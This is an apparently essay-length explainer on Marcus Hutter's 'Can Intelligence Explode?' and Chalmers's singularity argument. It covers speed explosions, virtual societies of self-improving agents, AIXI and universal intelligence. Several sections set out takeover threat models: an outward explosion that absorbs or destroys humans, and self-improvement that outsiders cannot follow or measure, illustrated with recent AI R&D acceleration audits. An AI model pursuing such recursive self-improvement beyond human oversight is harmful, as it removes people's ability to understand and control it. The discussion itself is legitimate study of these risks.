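# Marcus Hutter's "Can Intelligence Explode?": Superintelligence in a Virtual Society

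## Chalmers's argument and the virtual society Hutter adds to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines that design machines more intelligent than themselves. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter asked which quantity would rise sharply in such an explosion and whether anyone inside or outside the process could tell, while most writers on the subject have asked whether and when it will happen. Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University and ETH Zürich, meant the article as a supplement to David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), which he considered the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea in a respected philosophy journal.

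Both articles appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers, a philosopher, gave a plenary talk on the singularity at a 2010 conference in Tucson. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue at one of the conference parties. Philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others sent enough commentaries to fill two issues, and Hutter's is in the first. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted 26 articles. He classed about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical and three, including the economist Robin Hanson's, as mildly sceptical. He read about four, including Hutter's, as fully endorsing the claim that a singularity is likely.

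### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

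Chalmers rebuilt this as a chain of premises, so that an opponent has to state which link fails. He uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
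2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers keeps his time frames deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

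Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it much faster. In his reply to the commentators, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and anyone who wonders about the odds necessarily lives where it did evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined this objection.

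The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If programmers or a learning algorithm can reach the human level, a better program or longer training will probably exceed it. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Chalmers concedes that brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Emulations might still help indirectly, by running on faster hardware or by helping researchers understand how cognition works.

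The explosion comes in the step from AI+ to AI++. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose each system can design a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. By induction, the series never stops and eventually passes any given level of intelligence, including superintelligence. This argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

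The proportionality thesis could fail through diminishing returns. If a gain of 10% in one generation led to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep improving forever but level off about 21% above where it began. Chalmers leans toward accepting the thesis. He points out that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but a comparison between two humans is weak support for a rule about machines far more intelligent than either. Chalmers himself says that his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. Hutter adopts most of Chalmers's conclusions without repeating the reasons for them, so his article does not examine the thesis closely either.

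"Absent defeaters" means that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, and motivational ones, where people or machines do not want to build the next system or stop others from building it. If "defeater" covered anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be close to trivial, so Chalmers treats a ceiling on possible intelligence, or diminishing returns, as a structural obstacle, which would make the argument unsound.

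### The speed explosion

Good's argument is about better designs. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made a separate argument about faster hardware in 1985, which Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. Suppose that engineers double computing speed with every two years of work, and that human-level AIs then take over the engineering. The next doubling still takes two years of work as the AIs experience it. But once they run on the faster chips, they finish two years of work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three.

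| Doublings completed | Subjective years worked | Calendar years elapsed | Speed relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.875 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.996 | 1,024 |
| no limit | no limit | approaches 4 | no limit |

The calendar times form the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which adds up to 4 years. After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years have passed. Ten doublings, or twenty subjective years of engineering, take about 3.996 calendar years, and the infinitely many doublings still to come would fit into the remaining 34 hours. At each doubling, the speed equals 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the calendar time in years. This is hyperbolic growth, which Hutter assumes for the computers in his scenario. With ordinary exponential growth, doubling every two calendar years, the same ten doublings would take twenty years and the speed would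 never become infinite.

The sum comes to four years only if all the work speeds up along with the designers, including building and testing chips in physical factories. Chalmers distrusts forecasts based on hardware trends for a different reason. He thinks the main bottleneck to AI is finding the right algorithms. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete.

In Chalmers's account, either speed or intelligence could in principle explode without the other. He also imagines them rising together, with each generation of machines twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Both would then pass every finite level within four years, but after ten generations the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

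Physics almost certainly rules out the infinite limit. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics, or merely a finite supply of energy, would eventually stop the doublings. Hutter adds that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in finite time, but that modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers to it. Neither thinks this settles the question of an intelligence explosion, because present computers and human brains are probably nowhere near the limits. Hutter gives the example of turning the Earth into computronium, the theoretically best possible computer per unit of matter. The change would be finite, but the result would still be vastly different from anything people know.

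Hutter also cites Hanson's figures for earlier accelerations. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Hanson thought superhuman machines might cut the doubling time to a month or a week. Such a jump would be enormous but finite, and Hutter accepts that the process might end in a phase transition of this kind or in something less spectacular.

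Chalmers and Hutter use the word "singularity" differently. Chalmers means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Hutter reserves the word for an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He uses separate terms for a speed explosion, in which computing resources merely grow very fast, and an intelligence explosion.

### Hutter's virtual society

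Chalmers's argument concerns a line of machines, each designing the next. Hutter instead imagines many software agents living together in a virtual world (he calls it a "vorld"), where they cooperate, compete for resources and build their successors while the computers running them keep getting faster. He suggests picturing the online world Second Life with uploaded human minds, which are software copies made by scanning brains, as its first inhabitants. The agents could also come from machine learning, artificial evolution or traditional programming. Hutter doubts only that drugs or genetic engineering could improve biological brains enough.

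The whole article is a thought experiment. Hutter did not simulate a virtual society, and he calls his closing predictions speculative. He starts from three assumptions.

One of Hutter's assumptions is that everything in nature is computable, including human minds and bodies, so a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any of it. This is a strong claim, but Hutter says it mostly simplifies the discussion and that he could usually weaken it or do without it.

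Hutter also assumes that the agents are rational and already intelligent enough to construct a more intelligent generation. He mentions this assumption only briefly, but it is important. By Chalmers's reasoning, a world of uploads would not satisfy it merely by running faster, because emulation is not clearly an extendible method. Hutter's society therefore needs some way of improving minds as well as better computers.

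Finally, he assumes that no defeater intervenes. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, and Hutter agreed that disinclination was the most likely one, though "not very" likely. Neither had much confidence that people could resist pursuing the research. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the US government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Hutter compared the difficulty of resisting market forces to the slow progress of climate change talks, and suggested that the point of no return might already have passed.

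The wish to slow down has since become much more common in the AI industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a halt would be "infeasible and undesirable" but that developers need to slow down. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. A defeater in Chalmers's sense would have to stop the next system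 from being built, whereas this wait only delays it briefly.

### What Hutter finds missing

Hutter writes that he essentially agrees with all of Chalmers's analysis, but he complains that it leaves open what is exploding. Chalmers knew that many people doubt whether intelligence is a single measurable thing, so he offered a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version applies to any cognitive capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability might be an example. The argument also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, another capacity that people care about, such as some form of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then absent defeaters G will explode and H will rise with it.

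Hutter calls this a clever way to avoid defining intelligence, and mostly accepts it. But someone could accept every step and still not know what a society of such beings would look like or what its members would do all day. The choice of scale is also a problem. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answers that only measures close to the intuitive notion of intelligence are of interest. His argument then depends heavily on a notion he has chosen not to define, and on this point Hutter's objection seems to me stronger.

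Hutter's remedy is to ask first what unaccelerated humans and the agents themselves would notice as the computers speed up, and then to define intelligence formally. He introduces AIXI, his mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, only in the second step, so the early part of the article does not depend on it.

Hutter defers to Chalmers on consciousness, adding only his personal belief that uploading would preserve consciousness and identity. He also declines to judge which futures are desirable. People may have little power to choose between them if evolutionary forces cannot be beaten, and he regards desirability as necessarily subjective. He mentions diversity, friendly AI and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species as values someone might want to protect, but does not argue for any of them.

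## What people outside and inside the virtual world would experience

Hutter calls the unaccelerated humans outsiders and the software agents insiders. He concludes that as the computers get faster, outsiders would soon be unable to follow events, while insiders might notice nothing unusual.

### The view from outside

In Hutter's scenario, machines in real factories build the computers, much as they do now, while insiders send out blueprints for better computers and for better machines to make them. Humans contribute less and less because they are too slow and not intelligent enough. Eventually they can only watch a huge transformation of matter that they do not understand.

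In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into more and more efficient computers until it becomes computronium. For a while, outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. If the virtual world runs a thousand times faster than the outside, a recording of one virtual day takes almost three years to watch at a human pace. Meanwhile, another 2,700 years pass inside, even with no further acceleration. Later, the recording equipment can't keep up either, and outsiders can make only coarse statistical or thermodynamic measurements. Hutter doubts that they would still connect these with intelligence. They might see only an interesting physical process, like a black hole observed from a safe distance, and no sign of a society.

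Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information, even through a direct brain-computer interface. Outsiders could add artificial parts to their brains. Hutter expects those parts to gradually take over the thinking until the biological brain is superfluous and the person has become an insider.

Faster computers alone would only make outsiders lag behind the virtual society. Hutter grants that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, which he thinks unlikely, outsiders could replay their recordings and understand them for as long as their equipment could keep up. The virtual society would therefore become incomprehensible, as he claims, only if the insiders also became much more intelligent than humans, or at least developed a culture very different from any human one.

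In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of fixed efficiency. Outsiders lose the competition for the matter they also need. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and only until the virtual world expanded faster than they could travel. It would then destroy or absorb them. The speed of light also limits the explosion. In time *t*, a front moving at light speed *c* encloses a volume of (4/3)π(*ct*)³. If matter is spread fairly evenly, the number of computers can in the long run grow only as the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

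Hutter calls the inward explosion interesting and the outward one a threat. Computers are now becoming both faster and more numerous, and he expects outside constraints to decide which kind of growth dominates. He notes that people have recently turned inward, partly because they can design virtual worlds as they like and partly because the deep sea and space are expensive to explore. But inward growth stops at computronium. Hutter expects the insiders to still want more computing power at that point, and they would have to take more matter to get it, so an inward explosion may only postpone the threat.

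### Whether the society would look like noise

Hutter uses information theory to support his claim that outsiders would find the virtual society incomprehensible. Insiders have good reasons to compress their data, since compression saves memory and finding regularities is part of understanding anything, but perfectly compressed data look random.

The standard explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. Suppose *p* is the shortest program that prints a string *x*. If *p* contained a substantial pattern, someone could use the pattern to compress *p* and attach a short decoding routine, which would give a shorter program for *x*. This contradicts the assumption, so *p* contains no substantial pattern, and an outsider who sees only *p* cannot distinguish it from a series of coin flips.

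Hutter also makes a looser point about producing too much information. A library of all possible books contains no information as a whole, because a short instruction to print every possible book describes it completely. But a society would resemble this library only if it produced everything indiscriminately, and agents with limited memory have good reason to be selective.

The compression argument is sound for a perfectly compressed file, but a society has to do more than store files. Insiders could only approximate perfect compression, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. They would also have reasons to compress less than they could, since heavily compressed data can take a long time to unpack and one faulty bit can ruin a large part of a file. Reliable storage systems therefore add back some redundancy.

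The insiders in Hutter's scenario also depend on hardware. A physical factory must be able to build a working computer from their blueprints, and the computer needs energy and gives off heat. Outsiders could test each new computer and find it better than the last without deciphering any of the insiders' messages. Even if outsiders couldn't read the insiders' thoughts, they might still have strong evidence that something very capable was designing the machines.

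Chalmers likewise expects even an inward explosion to have external effects. He thinks an outward one would probably involve at least brief interaction with outsiders, or their sudden death. But he agrees with Hutter that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process.

### Earlier transitions and present measurements

Robin Hanson replied in *Hutter on Singularity* (2012), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that outsiders find a society harder to understand the faster it changes, as foragers did with farming societies and farmers did with industrial cities. But he said there was never a sharp boundary beyond which understanding became impossible.

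The precedent is a useful objection to Hutter's claim that intelligent interaction becomes impossible as abruptly as "after a brief period", but a weaker objection to his underlying reason. Foragers, farmers and factory workers had the same kind of brain running at the same speed, so a farmer could move to the city and learn how it worked. In Hutter's scenario, an outsider could learn how the virtual society worked only by becoming an insider.

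Hanson also questioned whether outsiders would lose their land quickly. Farmers wanted land and soon displaced foragers wherever they could farm or herd. Industry needed much less land, and farming has continued through many doublings of the industrial economy. Hanson saw no reason for the new economy to displace older uses of land quickly if it doesn't depend mainly on land either.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that AIs would want land to generate electricity and cool themselves. The units of time are a bigger problem for Hanson's reassurance. Farming has survived about two centuries of industry, or roughly thirteen doublings at fifteen years each. If a machine economy doubled every month, as Hanson has suggested it might, thirteen doublings would take just over a year, so a displacement that was slow when measured in doublings could still be very fast for the people living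 through it.

Outsiders already struggle to measure a much milder acceleration. After an 11-week investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still claim that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at its old pace.

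METR's second report that month was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR mainly measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human needs for them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for this length. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Outsiders can therefore measure how fast models are improving more reliably than how capable they are.

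Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment, which is also harder to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The current acceleration in AI happens through AI agents working in human companies, without a separate virtual society. Trade secrets and a lack of good tests hide part of it, but this is very different from the noise Hutter describes.

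### Three cases from inside

Insiders' experience depends on who gets the extra computing power. Hutter begins with a virtual world that gets none. Its inhabitants can easily duplicate virtual objects and direct their own artificial evolution, but they cannot build faster computers. They still have new inventions, fashions and art, which feel real to them. If they are cut off from the outside and know the computations that run their world, they already have a theory of everything. Their society might change suddenly or collapse, but Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible here even if the algorithms improve.

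He gives little argument for this. A fixed computer can run only a limited number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and intelligence cannot rise forever. But if the first inhabitants' programs use the hardware inefficiently, better programs might still produce an intelligence explosion before reaching that limit. Chalmers, who considers software the main bottleneck to AI, has more reason than Hutter to take this possibility seriously.

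In Hutter's second case, extra computing power speeds up all the inhabitants and their surroundings by the same factor, so they could not detect the change with any clock inside the virtual world. Only inhabitants who could observe the real world would notice anything, because it would seem to slow down. With hyperbolic acceleration, their infinite subjective future would fit into a finite amount of outside time, and the outside world would seem to come to a halt. Humans outside would seem slower to them but no less intelligent.

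Hutter contrasts this with falling into a black hole. An astronaut falling in crosses the Schwarzschild radius, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and reaches the singularity after a finite time by his own clock. A distant observer sees him move ever more slowly and never cross the boundary. In the virtual world, the insiders experience an infinite time, while an outside observer sees the process end in a finite time.

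In the third case, the extra computing power goes only to adding individuals. Each has as much computing power as before, so Hutter expects individual intelligence to remain bounded. The larger society may produce more inventions per year, and it might undergo an intelligence explosion as a single super-organism, though he is unsure. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that this effect continues without limit, and he sees no clear tendency for larger groups of people to make more intelligent decisions.

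Chalmers is more willing to count such gains. He argues that speed and numbers could produce something close to superintelligence even if human algorithms were already near the best possible. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, a speed-up of about 160 million times for each of them. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. An outsider would surely notice it, even if each of its component minds felt ordinary.

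He also expects insiders to notice more than Hutter allows. Acceleration is unlikely to be uniform, so they would probably have some slower process to compare themselves with. Better algorithms would change what the agents do as well as how soon they do it. Even if the whole world had accelerated together, an insider who solved a problem could learn from old records that earlier generations had failed to solve it.

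Hutter admits that his cases are caricatures and that a real virtual world would probably mix fast and slow agents of very different intelligence. He says an intelligence explosion might still be unobservable. That is possible, but the slower agents in such a world could watch the faster ones, which would allow the comparisons Chalmers has in mind.

### Speeding up only the agent or only its environment

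None of the three cases gives an individual more computing power relative to its surroundings. Hutter considers that case separately, using an agent that receives observations from an environment and acts on them. The ratio *r* is the number of computing steps the agent can complete per observation. Apart from the outside clock, only this ratio matters.

| What speeds up | Change in *r* | Effect on the agent's decisions |
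|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | None | The same decisions, sooner in outside time |
| Only the agent | Rises | More thought about each observation, but less new information per subjective hour |
| Only the environment | Falls | More information for each decision, but less thought about each piece |

Hutter expects a faster agent to make better decisions because it can reflect for longer before the world around it changes. When only the environment speeds up, the agent benefits like an office worker whose slow colleagues start replying immediately, but eventually more information arrives than it can process or even search. There may also be a limit to how much a faster agent can extract from a few observations, though Hutter is less sure of this one.

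More computing power helps only if the agent's algorithm uses it well. Many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, but in complicated learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible result. Hutter also asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. Chalmers would separate improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and let people stipulate which count as "intelligence".

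The most important case for what insiders experience is the agent that runs faster than its surroundings. It would see the virtual world around it slow down, and it could solve problems that it used to fail. Hutter's statement that individuals will not experience an intelligence explosion is reasonable if everything speeds up uniformly or the population grows. It doesn't follow if each agent receives more computing power, and Hutter later relies on such agents when he argues that competition will make them ever more intelligent.

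### Cheap copies and the value of a life

Hutter expects that, long before any singularity, copying a virtual being will be as easy as copying a file, unless the law or some general copy protection prevents it. Developing the first one is expensive, but each further copy needs only memory and computing time.

Minds that are easy to copy are also easy to experiment with, so Hutter predicts much greater diversity among them. People could design intelligences for particular economic roles, extending today's long specialist training. Some minds would run faster than others, and social progress would seem slow to the fast ones.

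Hutter also predicts that people will value a single life less. He thinks society values life largely because a life takes so much labour to produce and replace, and that people value their own lives because evolution selected organisms that did. He compares virtual lives with physical labour, which lost value when machines became cheap, and with lives in a game, where players take more risks because they can start again. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try a dangerous sport, since they would lose at most one day. Hutter expects governments to stop paying his own salary once a digital version of him does the same research at almost no cost. Hanson had also argued that people would value life less if it were cheap.

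These predictions about attitudes could come true whether or not the attitudes were justified. The examples mostly concern prices and replaceable services, so they are better evidence about how much a digital Hutter would earn than about whether his friends would mind his death. Hutter then makes a moral suggestion, that it may be "ethically acceptable" to freeze, modify or even kill AIs at will if they are abundant, if backups are available, or both. He also predicts that moral concerns may never lead to laws against experimenting on them.

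The abundance of AIs and the existence of backups are very different justifications for deleting an AI or experimenting on it. In Hutter's view, a person survives being copied or moved to different hardware, so being deleted and restored from a recent backup might amount to losing a day of memory. A million other AIs don't preserve one that someone permanently deletes. Restoring a backup also doesn't undo any suffering that an experiment caused before the restart.

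The suggestion is especially hard to reconcile with Hutter's personal belief that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether in software or in a brain. On that view, the AIs that people might kill at will would include conscious beings at least as intelligent as humans. Chalmers, who also thinks that software can be conscious, regards switching off a simulation with conscious AIs in it as a form of genocide. Hutter does not explain why this would be less serious if the AIs were easy to replace.

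## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Chalmers's argument about a self-amplifying capacity G avoids defining intelligence, but it requires G to have room to grow. In his formal version, G′ is the highest level of G that a system can give to another system it creates. He assumes that people can create a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1, and that G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, G grows at least δⁿ-fold in *n* generations. With a gain of 10% per generation, G passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation.

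An upper limit on G would eventually stop the series, but Chalmers's argument still holds if the limit lies above superintelligence. G can also be only loosely linked to H, the capacity that people care about. For example, better designers may not be happier themselves, but they may be better at creating happy machines.

Hutter complained that this tells us little about what ultra-intelligent beings would be like. It also makes the question of a limit hard to answer, because some capacities have a limit and others may not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that people could devise a suitable measure, because any measure they devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. Hutter instead uses a measure meant to apply to any agent, human or not.

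### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The reward represents the goal, so an environment might give it for winning a game or solving a puzzle. An agent's universal intelligence is

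Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, described by the probability of each action it might take after any given history.
- μ is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward it might send next.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1, because the definition includes only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
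- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed universal computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
- Σ means adding the results for all computable environments.

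The weights favour simple environments because intelligent reasoners generally prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer and so reward this preference.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since it fails at everything except chess. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments. A program that plans two steps ahead would do better still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and earn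 a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

### How AIXI works

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity as in the formula. After each observation, it raises the weights of environments that made the observation likely and lowers the others. Suppose two environments have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and they assigned the latest observation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.05 and 0.225, so the second environment now has about 82% of their combined weight.

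AIXI then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, calculates the expected total reward using the current weights, and takes the action that leads to the highest total. It does not need a separate instruction to explore, because it tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to increase later reward.

AIXI gets the top score on Υ almost by definition, because Υ is the expected reward in a weighted mixture of all computable environments, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI may still not do best in every individual environment. Hutter and Legg, who are among the report's co-authors, give an example in an earlier article. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player gets the note for a "Yes" and loses it for a "No", but the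 man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the 13th. By then an intelligent player has good reason to say "Yes", while someone who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive by luck.

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for an environment, it would have to rule out every shorter one, but no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without producing a result will eventually finish. Even if the lengths of the shortest programs were known, calculating the expected rewards would take far too much computation to be practical.

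Computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with an agent that has a finite table of AIXI's first moves. If the table is long enough, the rewards after it ends hardly affect the score. Computable agents therefore have an upper limit but no best member, because for each one a slightly better one exists. The proof doesn't show how to fill in the table. Known algorithms that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains.

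### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the choice of scale

Hutter uses games to show what an upper limit would mean. In a virtual world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, the inhabitants could easily learn to play perfectly. After that, faster computers would not make them more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but this takes far too much computation to be practical. Players could keep approaching the limit without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and harder games are easy to invent.

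Intelligence approaching an upper limit may or may not look like an explosion, depending on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score *I* rises steadily towards a perfect 1. He then measures the same program by 1/(1 − *I*), which grows without bound as *I* approaches 1.

| Score *I* | Gain | Rescaled score 1/(1 − *I*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | | 10 | |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 100 | 90 |
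| 0.999 | 0.009 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Both scales rank the programs in the same order, but as a program approaches perfection, its first score levels off at 1 and its second goes to infinity. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another on the first scale seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

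Dismissing the rescaled score as a trick is reasonable for chess, but not always. If a score of 0.99 means failing once in a hundred attempts, then 0.999 means failing once in a thousand, which is a large improvement for a surgeon but a trivial one in a casual game.

Chalmers's remark that his argument would fail on a logarithmic scale raises the same problem in reverse. If a capacity doubles in each generation, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its base-2 logarithm rises only from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Chalmers relies on intuition to choose between scales. Hutter has a formal definition of intelligence, but he also relies on intuition when he decides which chess scale shows the real gain.

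### How much room there is above humans

Hutter says that if AIXI has the highest possible Υ, an intelligence explosion is, at face value, impossible. He suggests two ways to avoid this conclusion.

Tiny differences in intelligence might have enormous effects. In a society of agents close to AIXI, an agent with a very slightly higher Υ might defeat all the others, much as a split second can decide a race. Hutter admits that the analogy is weak. The analogy also concerns the consequences of intelligence more than its amount, since a runner who wins by a hundredth of a second is not much faster than the runner-up.

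If intelligence has an upper limit, humans may be so far below it that approaching it would still look like an explosion to them. Humans are more intelligent than dogs and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and Hutter sees no good reason why the series should end near humans. He doubts that people are close to optimal but can't rule it out, because behaviour that once seemed irrational has often turned out to make sense given the person's actual goals. Even if much more intelligent machines are possible, he considers it unclear whether the result would count as an intelligence explosion.

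This second answer is much better. By Hutter's definitions, a maximum value of Υ rules out only an intelligence singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. An intelligence explosion is still possible if the maximum is high enough.

Chalmers thinks there is an evolutionary reason to believe superintelligence is possible, since he would be surprised if evolution had recently happened to come close to the upper limit of intelligence. A related worry is that humans are at a local peak, where every small change makes a mind worse even though much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers considers this less likely because minds can vary in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without moving in small steps. In a reply to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, he concedes that he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is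 possible.

Chalmers imagines a being that does the Manhattan Project's work in one second, but Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, doesn't measure speed. In their framework the environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a second and one that takes five years get the same score if they act identically. Chalmers's example therefore shows that machines could transform the world without a higher Υ, but not that Υ can rise much further.

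Genewein and colleagues include speed in their informal description of superintelligence, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem, and works perhaps ten times faster. They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if collectives of AIs count. They think the level it reaches may depend on diminishing returns or hard limits to computing. Many experiments also take time, however quickly the experimenter thinks. These constraints could stop progress long before AIXI's score became relevant.

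### The reference machine problem

The definition of Υ also does not specify the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so different machines can give the same environment different weights. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs after reading a translation program, or compiler. If the compilers in both directions have at most *c* bits, switching between the machines changes an environment's complexity by at most *c* bits.

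When a program predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. The program is also given the correct answer after every mistake. But an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, and a single bad action may be irreversible.

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents even if the agents stay the same. Suppose two environments have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and all others are ignored. Ann's program earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, so it scores 1/2. Ben's program does the opposite and scores 1/4. If another reference machine swaps the weights, Ann's program scores 1/4 and Ben's scores 1/2.

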